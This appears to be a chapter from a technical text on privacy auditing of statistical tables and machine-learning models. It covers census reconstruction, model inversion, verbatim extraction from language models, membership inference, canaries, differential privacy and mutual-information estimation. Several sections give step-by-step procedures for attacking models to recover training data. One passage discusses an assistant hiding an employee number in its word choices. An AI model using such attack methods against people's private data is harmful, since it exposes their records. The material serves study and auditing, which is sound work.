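Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues calculated how much two such reconstructions can differ. When ages are grouped, only one reconstruction fits for 70% of inhabited blocks, which have 97 million residents, and an outsider can confirm this from the published tables alone. The objection therefore fails for those blocks with grouped ages, but the tables often don't determine exact ages. The unique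 reconstruction also differs slightly from the original data, because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas to protect them before making the tables, although 96.4% of the swapped records still matched the original responses.

#### What a guess achieves

A more serious objection is that much of the match rate might be due to chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody living there 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 77.8% of people, so a guess should match on all four characteristics about 0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9% of the time. The Bureau's published match rate at the time was 46.48%.

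This comparison somewhat favors guessing, because many random guesses in the simulation can match the same person, whereas Abowd and colleagues let each real record match only once. In blocks with fewer than ten people, guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched just over 20% of records on age, sex, race and ethnicity together.

Ruggles and Van Riper also cite a Bureau experiment that scrambled half of the households before reconstruction. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, as one would expect if most matches were due to chance. In the later paper, swapping half of all housing units cut the match rate much more, from 46.6% to 32.7% on exact age and from 91.9% to 62.6% on grouped age. These larger drops are hard to explain if the reconstruction mostly succeeded by chance.

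Overall match rates don't settle the dispute, though, because most people resemble their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues linked the reconstructed records to a file of names by block, sex and age, and counted how often they assigned the correct race and ethnicity to a name. With an accurate file of names, they were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for assigning the most common race and ethnicity in the block. With commercial data from around 2010, the simpler method was more accurate, at 45.9% compared with 41.2%.

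The researchers argue that a correct guess about someone breaches confidentiality only if it depends on that person's own record. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census, so anyone can infer that a resident called Jane Doe is probably White. The inference would be just as good if Jane had never answered the census, so they don't count it as a breach.

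To isolate such inferences, they looked at the 3.4 million people who differed in race or ethnicity from most of their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block that only one list fits. With the accurate file of names, the reconstruction produced an answer for 2.4 million of them, and 95.2% of the answers were correct. Guessing in proportion to the block's actual mix got 20.2% right. Assigning the block's most common race and ethnicity got 2.5% right, but this is a less fair comparison because the rule was bound to fail for people chosen for differing from their neighbours. The reconstruction's accuracy dropped to 21.8% when the researchers processed the 2010 data with the Bureau's 2020 system, which adds noise to meet a standard called differential privacy.

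I think this largely resolves the argument.

The critics were right that the headline rates are not very informative, but the tables did expose individual records, as the Bureau said. The practical harm is less clear. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using census data to reveal an identified person's responses.

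### Inverting a model that suggests drug doses

A trained model's answers also depend on many people's records, but through a fitted formula instead of a table. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced the term "model inversion" for inferring a sensitive input from such a model. Their model was a linear regression fitted to the records of 2,644 patients. It predicted a patient's stable dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from details such as age, height, weight, race and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

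The attacker wants to know which variant of a gene a patient has. The attacker already has the model, the patient's actual dose, some of the patient's other details, the frequency of each variant and the typical size of the model's errors. The attack then takes four steps:

1. List the possible variants. VKORC1 has three.
2. For each variant, run the model with the patient's known details and note the predicted dose.
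3. Multiply the variant's frequency by the probability of seeing the actual dose if the prediction is as calculated.
4. Choose the variant with the highest result.

If other details are missing, the attacker repeats this for each of their possible values and adds up the results for each variant.

For example, suppose the model predicts 42, 32 and 22 mg a week for three equally common variants, its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mg, and the patient takes 25 mg a week. The third variant is the best guess. Knowing the dose raises its probability from 33% to about 48%, so the guess is still more likely to be wrong than right.

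In the experiment, the attack identified the VKORC1 variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. For CYP2C9, the attack was right about 75% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common variant.

### Recovering a face from a name

Trying every possible input is impossible for an image. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, therefore used gradient descent on face-recognition models. They trained the models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Given an image x, a model returns its confidence f(x) that the image shows a particular person. The attacker knows the person's name and minimises

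c(x) = 1 − f(x)

The search starts from a blank image. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the confidence, then adjusts all the pixels to raise it. The search ends when the confidence stops improving or reaches a set target, or after 5,000 steps.

The researchers tested the reconstructed faces by showing each one to online workers with five photographs and asking them to pick out the person or say that none of the photographs showed them. For the simplest of the three models, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and they identified the person up to 87% of the time when the person was present. Random choice among the six options would be right about 17% of the time. The photographs of the target came from outside the training set, so the workers had to recognise the person rather than a particular picture.

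The attack depended on fine detail in the confidence scores. When the researchers rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the search no longer produced a recognisable face.

### Typical of a class, or true of a person?

A common objection to model inversion is that it recovers the typical features of a class rather than facts about anyone in the training data. The face attack finds an image that the model strongly associates with a name. This identifies someone only because each class contained one person. If the class were "people with glasses", the same search might produce a convincing face that belonged to nobody.

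The warfarin results partly support the objection. The attack was only 3 percentage points more accurate for VKORC1 on patients in the training data than on other patients. Most of its 22-point advantage over guessing therefore came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose, which also holds for people outside the training data. A patient may still object to a stranger inferring their genes, but leaving their record out of the training data would hardly have helped. The small difference persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the experiment with other splits of the data, so the model also leaked a little about the patients in its training data.

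The 2015 paper has a clearer case of leakage about individuals. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees trained on survey responses, including answers about infidelity. A decision tree sorts people into branches by a series of questions, and the service hosting these trees published how many training respondents fell into each branch. An attack that used these counts to infer infidelity produced no false positives for people in the training data, but it was much less precise for people outside it. General facts about who cheats can't explain that difference, because they would apply to both groups.

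### Extracting text word for word

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text verbatim. Carlini and colleagues recovered such passages from GPT-2 in 2021, and Nasr and colleagues recovered them from ChatGPT in 2023. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tests whether whole books can be recovered from four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3). The researchers first gave a model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and checked whether its continuation roughly matched the real one. If it did, they repeatedly asked the model to continue. Extraction sometimes failed, but a failure doesn't show that the model had not memorised the book.

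A long verbatim match is much stronger evidence than a plausible face or a likely gene. Suppose a good language model that wasn't trained on a book needs 3 bits per token to encode the book's text. Its chance of producing the next 100 tokens exactly is then about 2⁻³⁰⁰, or 1 in 10⁹⁰. The opening phrase supplies very little of this information, so if the model can't search the web, the rest must come from the model itself. The rough match in the first stage is weaker evidence, since a model could produce some of the match by imitating the style.

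Even an exact match doesn't show which document the model learned from. Famous passages appear in reviews, study guides and quotation sites, so a model could reproduce one without having been trained on the book itself.

### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much training data a model can store. They trained models on random data, which contain no general patterns to learn, so a model that predicts the data better after training must have memorised some of them. The number of bits saved in encoding the data with the trained model measures how much it memorised.

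As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore store about 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for thousands of books, but a training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, would contain about a thousand times more information. Such a model can't have memorised most of its training text, although it could still have memorised a particular page. Morris and colleagues found that with larger datasets, models began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples.

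Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a different family of transformers stored about 0.78 bits per parameter when it had to memorise random labels. These numbers come from different models and tasks, so an auditor can't assume 3.6 bits per parameter for every system.

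Estimates of memorisation also depend on how it is counted. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters, the small trainable components described earlier, memorised up to 2.00 bits per parameter on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each random training sequence contained 704 bits, and the researchers counted a sequence as partly memorised only if the model could encode it in fewer. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured memorisation was zero for the largest dataset. Yet training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode even unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840, so the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. It may also have partly learned individual sequences without getting any below the 704-bit threshold. The capacity estimates are therefore lower bounds.

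### Beating the best guess

Suppose the company with the complaint summaries trains an assistant on its old complaint files, and an auditor asks for the complaint from employee 40,213. The assistant can write a convincing complaint whether or not it has memorised any of the files. Some details will be right simply because many complaints are about the same few things.

As with prompts, the auditor needs to compare the result with the best guess someone could make without the output. If that guess gives the true answer probability p, and the output changes the probability to q, the gain is log₂(q/p) bits. For Jane Doe's race, p is 0.967, so even complete certainty adds only 0.05 bits, compared with 16 for the employee number. The auditor has to average over all cases, including those where the gain is negative.

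Unusual records make the best test because general knowledge is least helpful for guessing them. The census tables looked no more revealing than a simple guess until the researchers focused on people who differed from their neighbours. An auditor should choose these records before seeing the assistant's answers, because selecting the successes afterwards would make lucky guesses look like memorised records.

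A gain over population statistics can still come from general patterns that the assistant learned from other people's records, as most of the warfarin result did. The ideal control would be the same assistant trained without the record. Abowd and colleagues considered the equivalent for the census but found it computationally infeasible, because they would have had to redo the whole process for each person. A control that takes less computation is to ask the assistant about complaints it never trained on, such as ones filed after its training ended. These have to be similar in subject and style to the ones it trained on, or the assistant may do worse on them simply because the complaints have changed.

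## Membership inference: testing for one bit about the training set

The best control for a reconstructed record is the same model trained without it, and membership inference builds a whole test around that comparison. The auditor already has the full text of a complaint and wants to know only whether the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set up the test as a game:

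1. A challenger trains a model on records drawn at random from some population.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they pick one from the same population that was not in it.
3. The auditor gets the record and may query the model.
4. The auditor guesses how the coin landed.

The source S is the coin toss that decides whether the record goes into the training set, so H(S) is one bit. This is the smallest possible reconstruction task, because a source with only one possible value leaves nothing to recover. The auditor doesn't have to rebuild any part of the record, so the test can detect traces far too weak to reconstruct it from.

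Without the model, the auditor would guess the toss correctly half the time. If the model's outputs raise that to 60%, then by Fano's inequality they carry at least 1 − h(0.6) ≈ 0.03 bits about the toss. This small amount of information can only have come from the model, because records inside and outside the training set look alike on average. Someone who reads the assistant's summaries doesn't learn which old complaints it trained on, so an auditor who beats chance has found information about the training set that the outputs don't display.

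### Comparing models with and without the record

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Training lowers this loss, so the auditor guesses that a record was in the training set if its loss is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies small photographs, and guessed correctly about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, only 48% were in the training set, because some photographs are so easy that any decent model has a low loss on them without training on them.

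Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, allows for how easy each record is. Suppose the company also has a model that sorts complaints by subject, and the auditor wants to know whether it trained on one particular complaint. The attack takes five steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar complaints, so that half of them include the complaint in question and half don't.
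2. Note the probability p that each reference model gives to the complaint's correct subject, and convert it to a score, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the results roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the complaint and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. Calculate the same score for the model under audit.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. Guess "in" if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

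For example, suppose the "in" scores average 4, the "out" scores average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The audited model gives the correct subject a probability of 98.9%, which is a score of 4.5. That is 0.5 standard deviations from the "in" average and 2.5 from the "out" average, so the ratio is

Λ = e^((2.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e³ ≈ 20

Since the coin was fair, the complaint was in the training set with probability 20/21, or about 95%. Measured the same way as for reconstructed records, the information gain is log₂(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.93 bits.

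For a routine complaint about parking, the averages are 4.6 and 4.4. The same score of 4.5 now gives a ratio of exactly 1, so the auditor learns nothing, although the model is just as confident as before. An attack that uses only the loss would give both complaints the same result.

If the auditor knew both distributions exactly, no other test based on this score could identify more members at the same rate of false alarms. But the auditor has to estimate them, which takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for most of their experiments. They also tested a version that takes less computation because it needs only models trained without the record, and it did slightly worse.

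### Why rare false alarms matter more than average accuracy

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the auditor correctly calls "in". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that the auditor wrongly calls "in". Raising the threshold lowers both. For the first complaint above, a score threshold of 4.5 gives a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 0.6%, while a threshold of about 5.1 gives 14% and 0.1%.

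Average accuracy hides this trade-off. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone.

Real attacks differ in the same way. On the photograph model, the loss attack had an accuracy of 59.4% but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual records had an accuracy of 53.5% but identified 2.2% of members at that FPR. The likelihood-ratio attack had an accuracy of 63.8% and identified 8.4% of members.

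Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC has the same weakness as accuracy, because it averages performance over all false-positive rates, including those too high for an auditor to accept.

Even a low FPR is an average over records. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found groups of records whose FPR was up to several thousand times that of the whole dataset. An auditor who relies on the overall FPR could be badly wrong about an unusual complaint.

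### What the tests find in language models

Early membership inference attacks on large language models performed poorly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. They pointed out that these models are trained on most of their enormous datasets only about once. They also found that the line between text inside and outside the training set is unclear, because on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

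Other papers had reported much better results, but many of them drew their members and non-members from different distributions. One popular benchmark took its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written in 2023 or later. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an auditor can separate these without using the model. At an FPR of 5%, the best published attack, which used a model, identified 43.2% of members. Checking only the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

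"Blind" baselines, which guess membership from the text alone without using the model, beat the best reported attack on eight datasets. The cues could be subtle. One dataset compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a conference template. These baselines serve the same purpose as guessing a person's race from their neighbours' race in the census dispute.

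*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a control that replaces the audited model with one trained on entirely different data and repeats the analysis with the same labels. Any success against the replacement must come from differences between the records, so only the additional success against the audited model counts as leakage.

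The simple attacks still do poorly in a fair comparison. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text that a model trained on just before some point in training with text it trained on just after. The two sets should be similar because developers shuffle training data. Blind baselines scored at chance on this split, as they should, and none of the six published attacks tested did significantly better on Pythia models.

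#### Stronger attacks

These near-chance results could mean that language models retain hardly any trace of a single document, or that the attacks were too weak to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack, the likelihood-ratio attack clearly beat chance, with AUC ranging from 0.547 to 0.699 for models trained once on an amount of data suited to their size. Repeated training on the same data made the attack much more successful, and AUC for a 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

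The traces were much too weak for verbatim extraction. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores on one model, 713 were in the training set, but even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closest to playing the coin-toss game on a real model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The Institute's original run used the same data apart from the inserted documents, so its model served as a nearly ideal reference.

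The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document's average log probability rose more than its partner's. The average difference was 0.022 nats per token, but it varied so much between pairs (standard deviation 0.031) that single documents were hard to classify. Even with the original run as a reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the test identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Without any reference model, the best attack on the same documents had an AUC of 0.566. This comparison is good evidence that earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak, and not only because the traces were faint.

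Pooling documents makes the test far more powerful, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 with a reference model that had seen the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version of the model from before the final stage.

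But pooling can also make a mistaken comparison look certain. Training the model on scientific papers made similar papers that were never inserted more probable by 0.042 nats per token. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023 nats. In a comparison of 13 such never-inserted papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

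### Planted records and a valid false-positive rate

To prove that a commercial model was trained on a document, an auditor has to know the test's false positive rate, which is how often it would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the auditor can't determine this rate for ordinary documents. The auditor can't retrain the model without the document, and other documents known to be outside the training set may differ from it in date, subject or style.

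Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews, news stories and fan pages about him.

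A canary avoids these problems. It is an artificial record that the auditor draws at random from a known list and plants in the data. Suppose the company adds a random 16-bit code to one of its complaint files. The auditor later calculates the model's loss on all 65,536 possible codes and ranks them, with the lowest loss first. If the model never trained on the code, the draw has nothing to do with the ranking, so the planted code is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. Its chance of landing in the top k is therefore

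FPR ≤ k / 65,536

For k = 64, that is about 0.1%. The auditor needs no reference models and no assumption about how the model works. The test does require that the draw was uniform, that it could affect the model only through the planted record, and that the auditor fixed k in advance. A meaningless string hidden in a web page helps meet the second condition, because other pages are unlikely to mention it.

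*The Secret Sharer* (2018) used canaries to test for memorisation, including in Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails. Its measure, called exposure, puts the rank into bits. As *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) defines it,

exposure = log₂ |𝒴| − log₂ r

where |𝒴| is the number of possible codes and r is the rank of the true one. Rank 64 out of 65,536 gives an exposure of 10 bits, and rank 1 gives the maximum of 16. Exposure is not mutual information, because luck alone produces some of it. A model that never saw the code would average about 1.4 bits, but it would reach 10 bits less than once in a thousand draws.

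The result of a canary test applies only to the planted record, which auditors usually make strange or repeat many times so that the model will memorise it. An ordinary complaint that appears once may leave a much weaker trace.

### A ceiling from differential privacy

Differential privacy, the standard behind the noise in the 2020 census, limits how well any membership test can do. A training procedure meets it if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. One such result is "the auditor guesses in". If the record was in the training set, the probability of that guess is the TPR, and if not, it is the FPR. So

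TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 limits the TPR to at most about 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%. This limit applies to every auditor, whatever their method and however many reference models they have. The same guarantee allows an average accuracy of up to 73%, which is another reason to look at low false-positive rates.

Auditors also use the inequality in reverse, to check a developer's claim about ε. Rearranging it gives

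ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The photograph model's TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% would rule out any ε below about 4.4 if δ were 0 and the rates were exact. Measured rates are never exact, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses a cautiously low estimate of the TPR and a cautiously high estimate of the FPR. This caution matters most when false alarms are rare, because the true FPR could still be about 0.3% even if an auditor sees no false alarms in 1,000 trials.

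Training a new model for every trial would take far too long. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the auditor tosses a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training set, trains one model, and guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. A low result from this audit doesn't show that ε is low, since better canaries might have revealed more.

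### From the model to a particular output

Most of these tests require the model's probabilities for a record that the auditor supplies. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor could use only text the model writes. They selected each of 1,000 canaries by coin toss, trained a language model on film reviews plus the selected canaries, and had it write new reviews. The auditor saw only the new reviews and estimated each canary's probability by counting which words followed which.

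The most successful version on film reviews reached an AUC of 0.76, with each selected canary appearing 16 times in the training data. The new reviews copied almost nothing visible from the canaries. Each canary had 50 words. On average, the roughly 685,000 words of new reviews contained 29.6 of a canary's word pairs if it had been in the training data and 28.0 if it had not. Runs of eight words from a canary hardly ever appeared in either case. The new reviews therefore carried information about the training set that no ordinary reader would notice.

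This test and a test with access to the model worked best with different canaries. Very strange canaries were the easiest to detect from the model's probabilities, but they affected its normal writing so little that detection from the reviews fell towards chance. A canary test on a model's text can therefore miss a record that the model has memorised well.

A successful test relies on evidence spread thinly over the whole collection of reviews, so it doesn't show that any one review contained a message. The evidence can exist even if neither the model nor anyone else put it there for a reader to find.

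Membership also has little to do with the complaint assistant's synonym code. The employee number in that example comes from the prompt, so the assistant could encode it perfectly without having trained on any complaints. Differential privacy for its training data wouldn't prevent this, because the guarantee doesn't cover what users type in later.

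## Estimating mutual information, and the limits of the estimates

A membership test checks for a single bit of information. To find out how many bits an output carries about a richer source, such as an employee number, an auditor has to estimate the mutual information, I(S;Z), from examples. Calculating it exactly would require the probability of every combination of source and output, and nobody can list every possible text or image and count how often each occurs.

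Counting gives badly wrong estimates when every output is different. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 summaries, each about a different employee, from the assistant that picks its synonyms by tossing a coin. If no two summaries are identical, each text occurs with only one employee number, so the text appears to determine the number. The estimate is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, but the true value is zero.

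Most current methods therefore train a model on a task it can do only if the output carries information about the source, then convert the model's success into a lower bound on the mutual information.

### Predicting the source

The most direct task is to predict the source from the output, as the prompt inverters do. Let q(s|z) be the probability that a predictor gives to source s after seeing output z, and let L be its average loss in bits, −log₂ q(s|z). No predictor can have an average loss below H(S|Z), so

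I(S;Z) ≥ H(S) − L

If the employee number has 16 bits of entropy and the predictor's average loss L is 4 bits, the summaries carry at least 12 bits of information about the number. The auditor has to measure L on summaries that the predictor did not train on, because memorised examples would lower L and inflate the estimate.

This bound requires the entropy of the source, which is easy to calculate for employee numbers but unknown for a photograph or a free-text complaint. Poole, Ozair and colleagues point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that L can still show which of two outputs carries more information about the same source.

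McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, estimated the entropy with a second model, which predicts the source without seeing the output, and then subtracted one model's loss from the other's. Both losses are too high by unknown amounts, so the difference can be wrong in either direction. They estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for pairs of English and German sentences with the same meaning. For shuffled pairs, which should share almost no information, they got about −2.5 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

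### Telling matched pairs from shuffled ones

Another approach removes the need to know H(S). A model called a critic gives each pair of source and output a score f(s,z), which should be high if the two belong together. The derivation takes three steps, in nats:

1. Turn the scores into a predictor, q(s|z) = p(s) e^f(s,z) / C(z). Here C(z) is the average of e^f(s,z) over all sources, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
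2. Put this predictor into the previous bound. The p(s) cancels the entropy of the source, which leaves the average score of matched pairs minus the average of ln C(z).
3. Replace the average of ln C(z) with the logarithm of the average. This is never smaller, so the result is still a lower bound.

The result is the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(S;Z) ≥ E_matched[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

The auditor makes shuffled pairs by combining each summary with the number behind a different summary. *MINE* (Belghazi et al., 2018) trains a neural network to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

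For the synonym code, a suitable critic scores 20 if the synonyms spell out the number and 0 if they don't. One shuffled pair in 65,536 matches by chance, and the bound comes to 11.09 nats, which is the full 16 bits. But this result requires the exact average over shuffled pairs. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs has a 98% chance of containing no match, in which case the second term is ln 1 = 0 and the estimate is 20 nats, or 29 bits, for a source that contains only 16. With the same sample, a critic that scored matches at 100 would give 144 bits.

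Poole and colleagues note that MINE's estimates from samples are neither lower nor upper bounds. To get a safe lower bound, an auditor has to allow for accidental matches too rare to have appeared in N samples, and McAllester and Stratos show that this limits the estimate to ln N. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

### Picking the source from a line-up

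InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), is more stable. The critic gets one output and K candidate sources. One candidate is the true source, and the others are random. If L is the average number of bits the critic needs to identify the right candidate, then

I(S;Z) ≥ log₂ K − L

The InfoNCE estimate, in bits, is log₂ K minus the critic's average cross-entropy loss, where K is the number of candidates among which the critic tries to identify the true match. Uniform guessing gives a loss of log₂ K and therefore an estimate of zero. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With 1,024 candidates, that limit is 10 bits, even if the output carries 10,000.

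Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that InfoNCE also falls short when the true value is below log₂ K, because random candidates sometimes fit as well as the right one. Suppose the source is one of four equally likely departments, the summary names it, and the line-up has four candidates. The true value is 2 bits, but the same department often appears more than once, so even a perfect critic averages only 1.32 bits. (The paper gives 1.19 bits as the most InfoNCE can report for a true value of 2 bits and four candidates. This example shows that the real limit is higher.)

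Their remedy is to include some line-ups that don't contain the right source. The critic then has to learn the ratio by which the output changes each source's probability, instead of only ranking the candidates. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives an estimate that isn't capped at log₂ K but can be too high.

### A limit on every general-purpose method

A better critic or a cleverer formula can't remove the ceiling entirely. The main theorem of McAllester and Stratos covers any method that turns N pairs into a number and guarantees, for every possible distribution, that the number is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. For any such method and N of at least 50, the number is at most

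2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A million pairs give at most 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. Certifying 128 bits this way would take more than 10¹⁸ pairs.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. Suppose an output repeats its source, so the mutual information equals the source's entropy. A million samples will almost certainly contain no repeats whether there are 150 trillion equally likely sources or 2¹²⁸, so the auditor can't tell the two cases apart. A method that is safe in the smaller case can't return more than log₂ of 150 trillion, about 47 bits, so it can't return more in the larger case either.

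#### Planting a secret

The theorem applies only to "distribution-free" methods, which must work without any assumption about the distribution of the sources. An auditor who draws the sources at random already knows their distribution. If the secret is a uniform 128-bit string, H(S) is exactly 128 bits, and the auditor only has to estimate H(S|Z).

Suppose the auditor gives the assistant a new secret in each of 300 trials, and a reconstructor that the auditor fixed beforehand recovers every one from the output. The calculation then takes three steps:

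1. Find the highest error rate e that is still plausible. If e were above 1%, a run of 300 successes would have a probability below 5%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So e is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.
2. Use Fano's inequality to limit the remaining uncertainty: H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(2¹²⁸ − 1). For e = 0.01, this is 0.08 + 1.28 = 1.36 bits.
3. Subtract it from the entropy: I(S;Z) ≥ 128 − 1.36 ≈ 126.6 bits.

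With 300 pairs, the general limit on the estimate is about 24 bits. An estimate based on planted secrets can exceed this limit because the auditor already knows that the secrets don't come from a small pool. The trials must be independent, and the reconstructor must be able to learn the secret only from the output.

Fano's inequality, as used here, counts only exact recoveries. If a reconstructor always got exactly one of the 128 bits wrong, at a random position, it would never recover the secret, and the calculation above would show no information. But each guess would narrow the secret down to 128 possibilities, leaving 7 bits of uncertainty, so the output would carry at least 121 bits. The prediction bound captures this information if the predictor spreads its probability over all 128 possibilities.

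A test with a planted secret also shows only how the assistant handles planted secrets. It might encode a random string when asked but never put an employee number into an ordinary summary.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and low estimates

Predictors and critics give only lower bounds on mutual information, so a low estimate doesn't show that little information is present. A weak predictor or critic can give a bound of zero for any output. For example, a critic that uses only the subject of each complaint would detect none of the 16 bits in the synonyms.

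To show that an output carries little information, the auditor needs an upper bound. This is possible when the auditor can calculate p(z|s), the probability that the assistant writes exactly this text given this source. For any other model q that predicts the text without knowing the source,

I(S;Z) ≤ E[log₂ p(z|s) − log₂ q(z)]

This limits the information whatever code the assistant uses. For the synonym code, suppose q matches the assistant everywhere except in the 16 synonyms, where q gives each word of a pair a probability of one half. The text is then 2¹⁶ times as likely under the assistant as under q, so the bound is exactly 16 bits. A q that predicts the text less well raises the bound, so the bound still holds. But the auditor estimates the average from a sample, and could miss an assistant that leaks a lot in one summary out of 10,000.

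Poole and colleagues also show how to get q from the assistant itself by averaging the text's probability over a batch of sources. Leaving the true source out of this average gives an upper bound, and including it gives the InfoNCE lower bound. With a strict code, however, the upper bound is infinite, because a summary has zero probability under every other employee number.

Hidden information is harder to bound than the total because it is a difference, I(S;Z) − I(S;V(Z)). Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound in either direction. If the predictor trained on paraphrases is weak, the visible part looks too small and the hidden part too large. A valid lower bound on the hidden part needs a lower bound on the total and an upper bound on the visible part.

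### Tests of the estimators

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested several types of estimator on data with known mutual information. No type was best in every case. Methods that measure distances between neighbouring data points did best with only a few variables, but were too slow for raw images. Critic-based methods such as MINE and InfoNCE gave estimates that were much too low when the true mutual information was high. Estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, did better in those cases but needed more samples, and tended to overestimate when they had too few.

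In one test, the researchers paired handwritten digits by brightness so that each pair shared exactly 5 nats of information. MINE was off by 2.3 nats, and the diffusion-based method by 0.93. In another test, a diffusion-based estimator found about 100 of the 128 nats shared by normally distributed variables, but only 50 after the researchers transformed each variable to be uniform. This transformation doesn't change the mutual information, so the drop was due entirely to the change in the variables' distributions.

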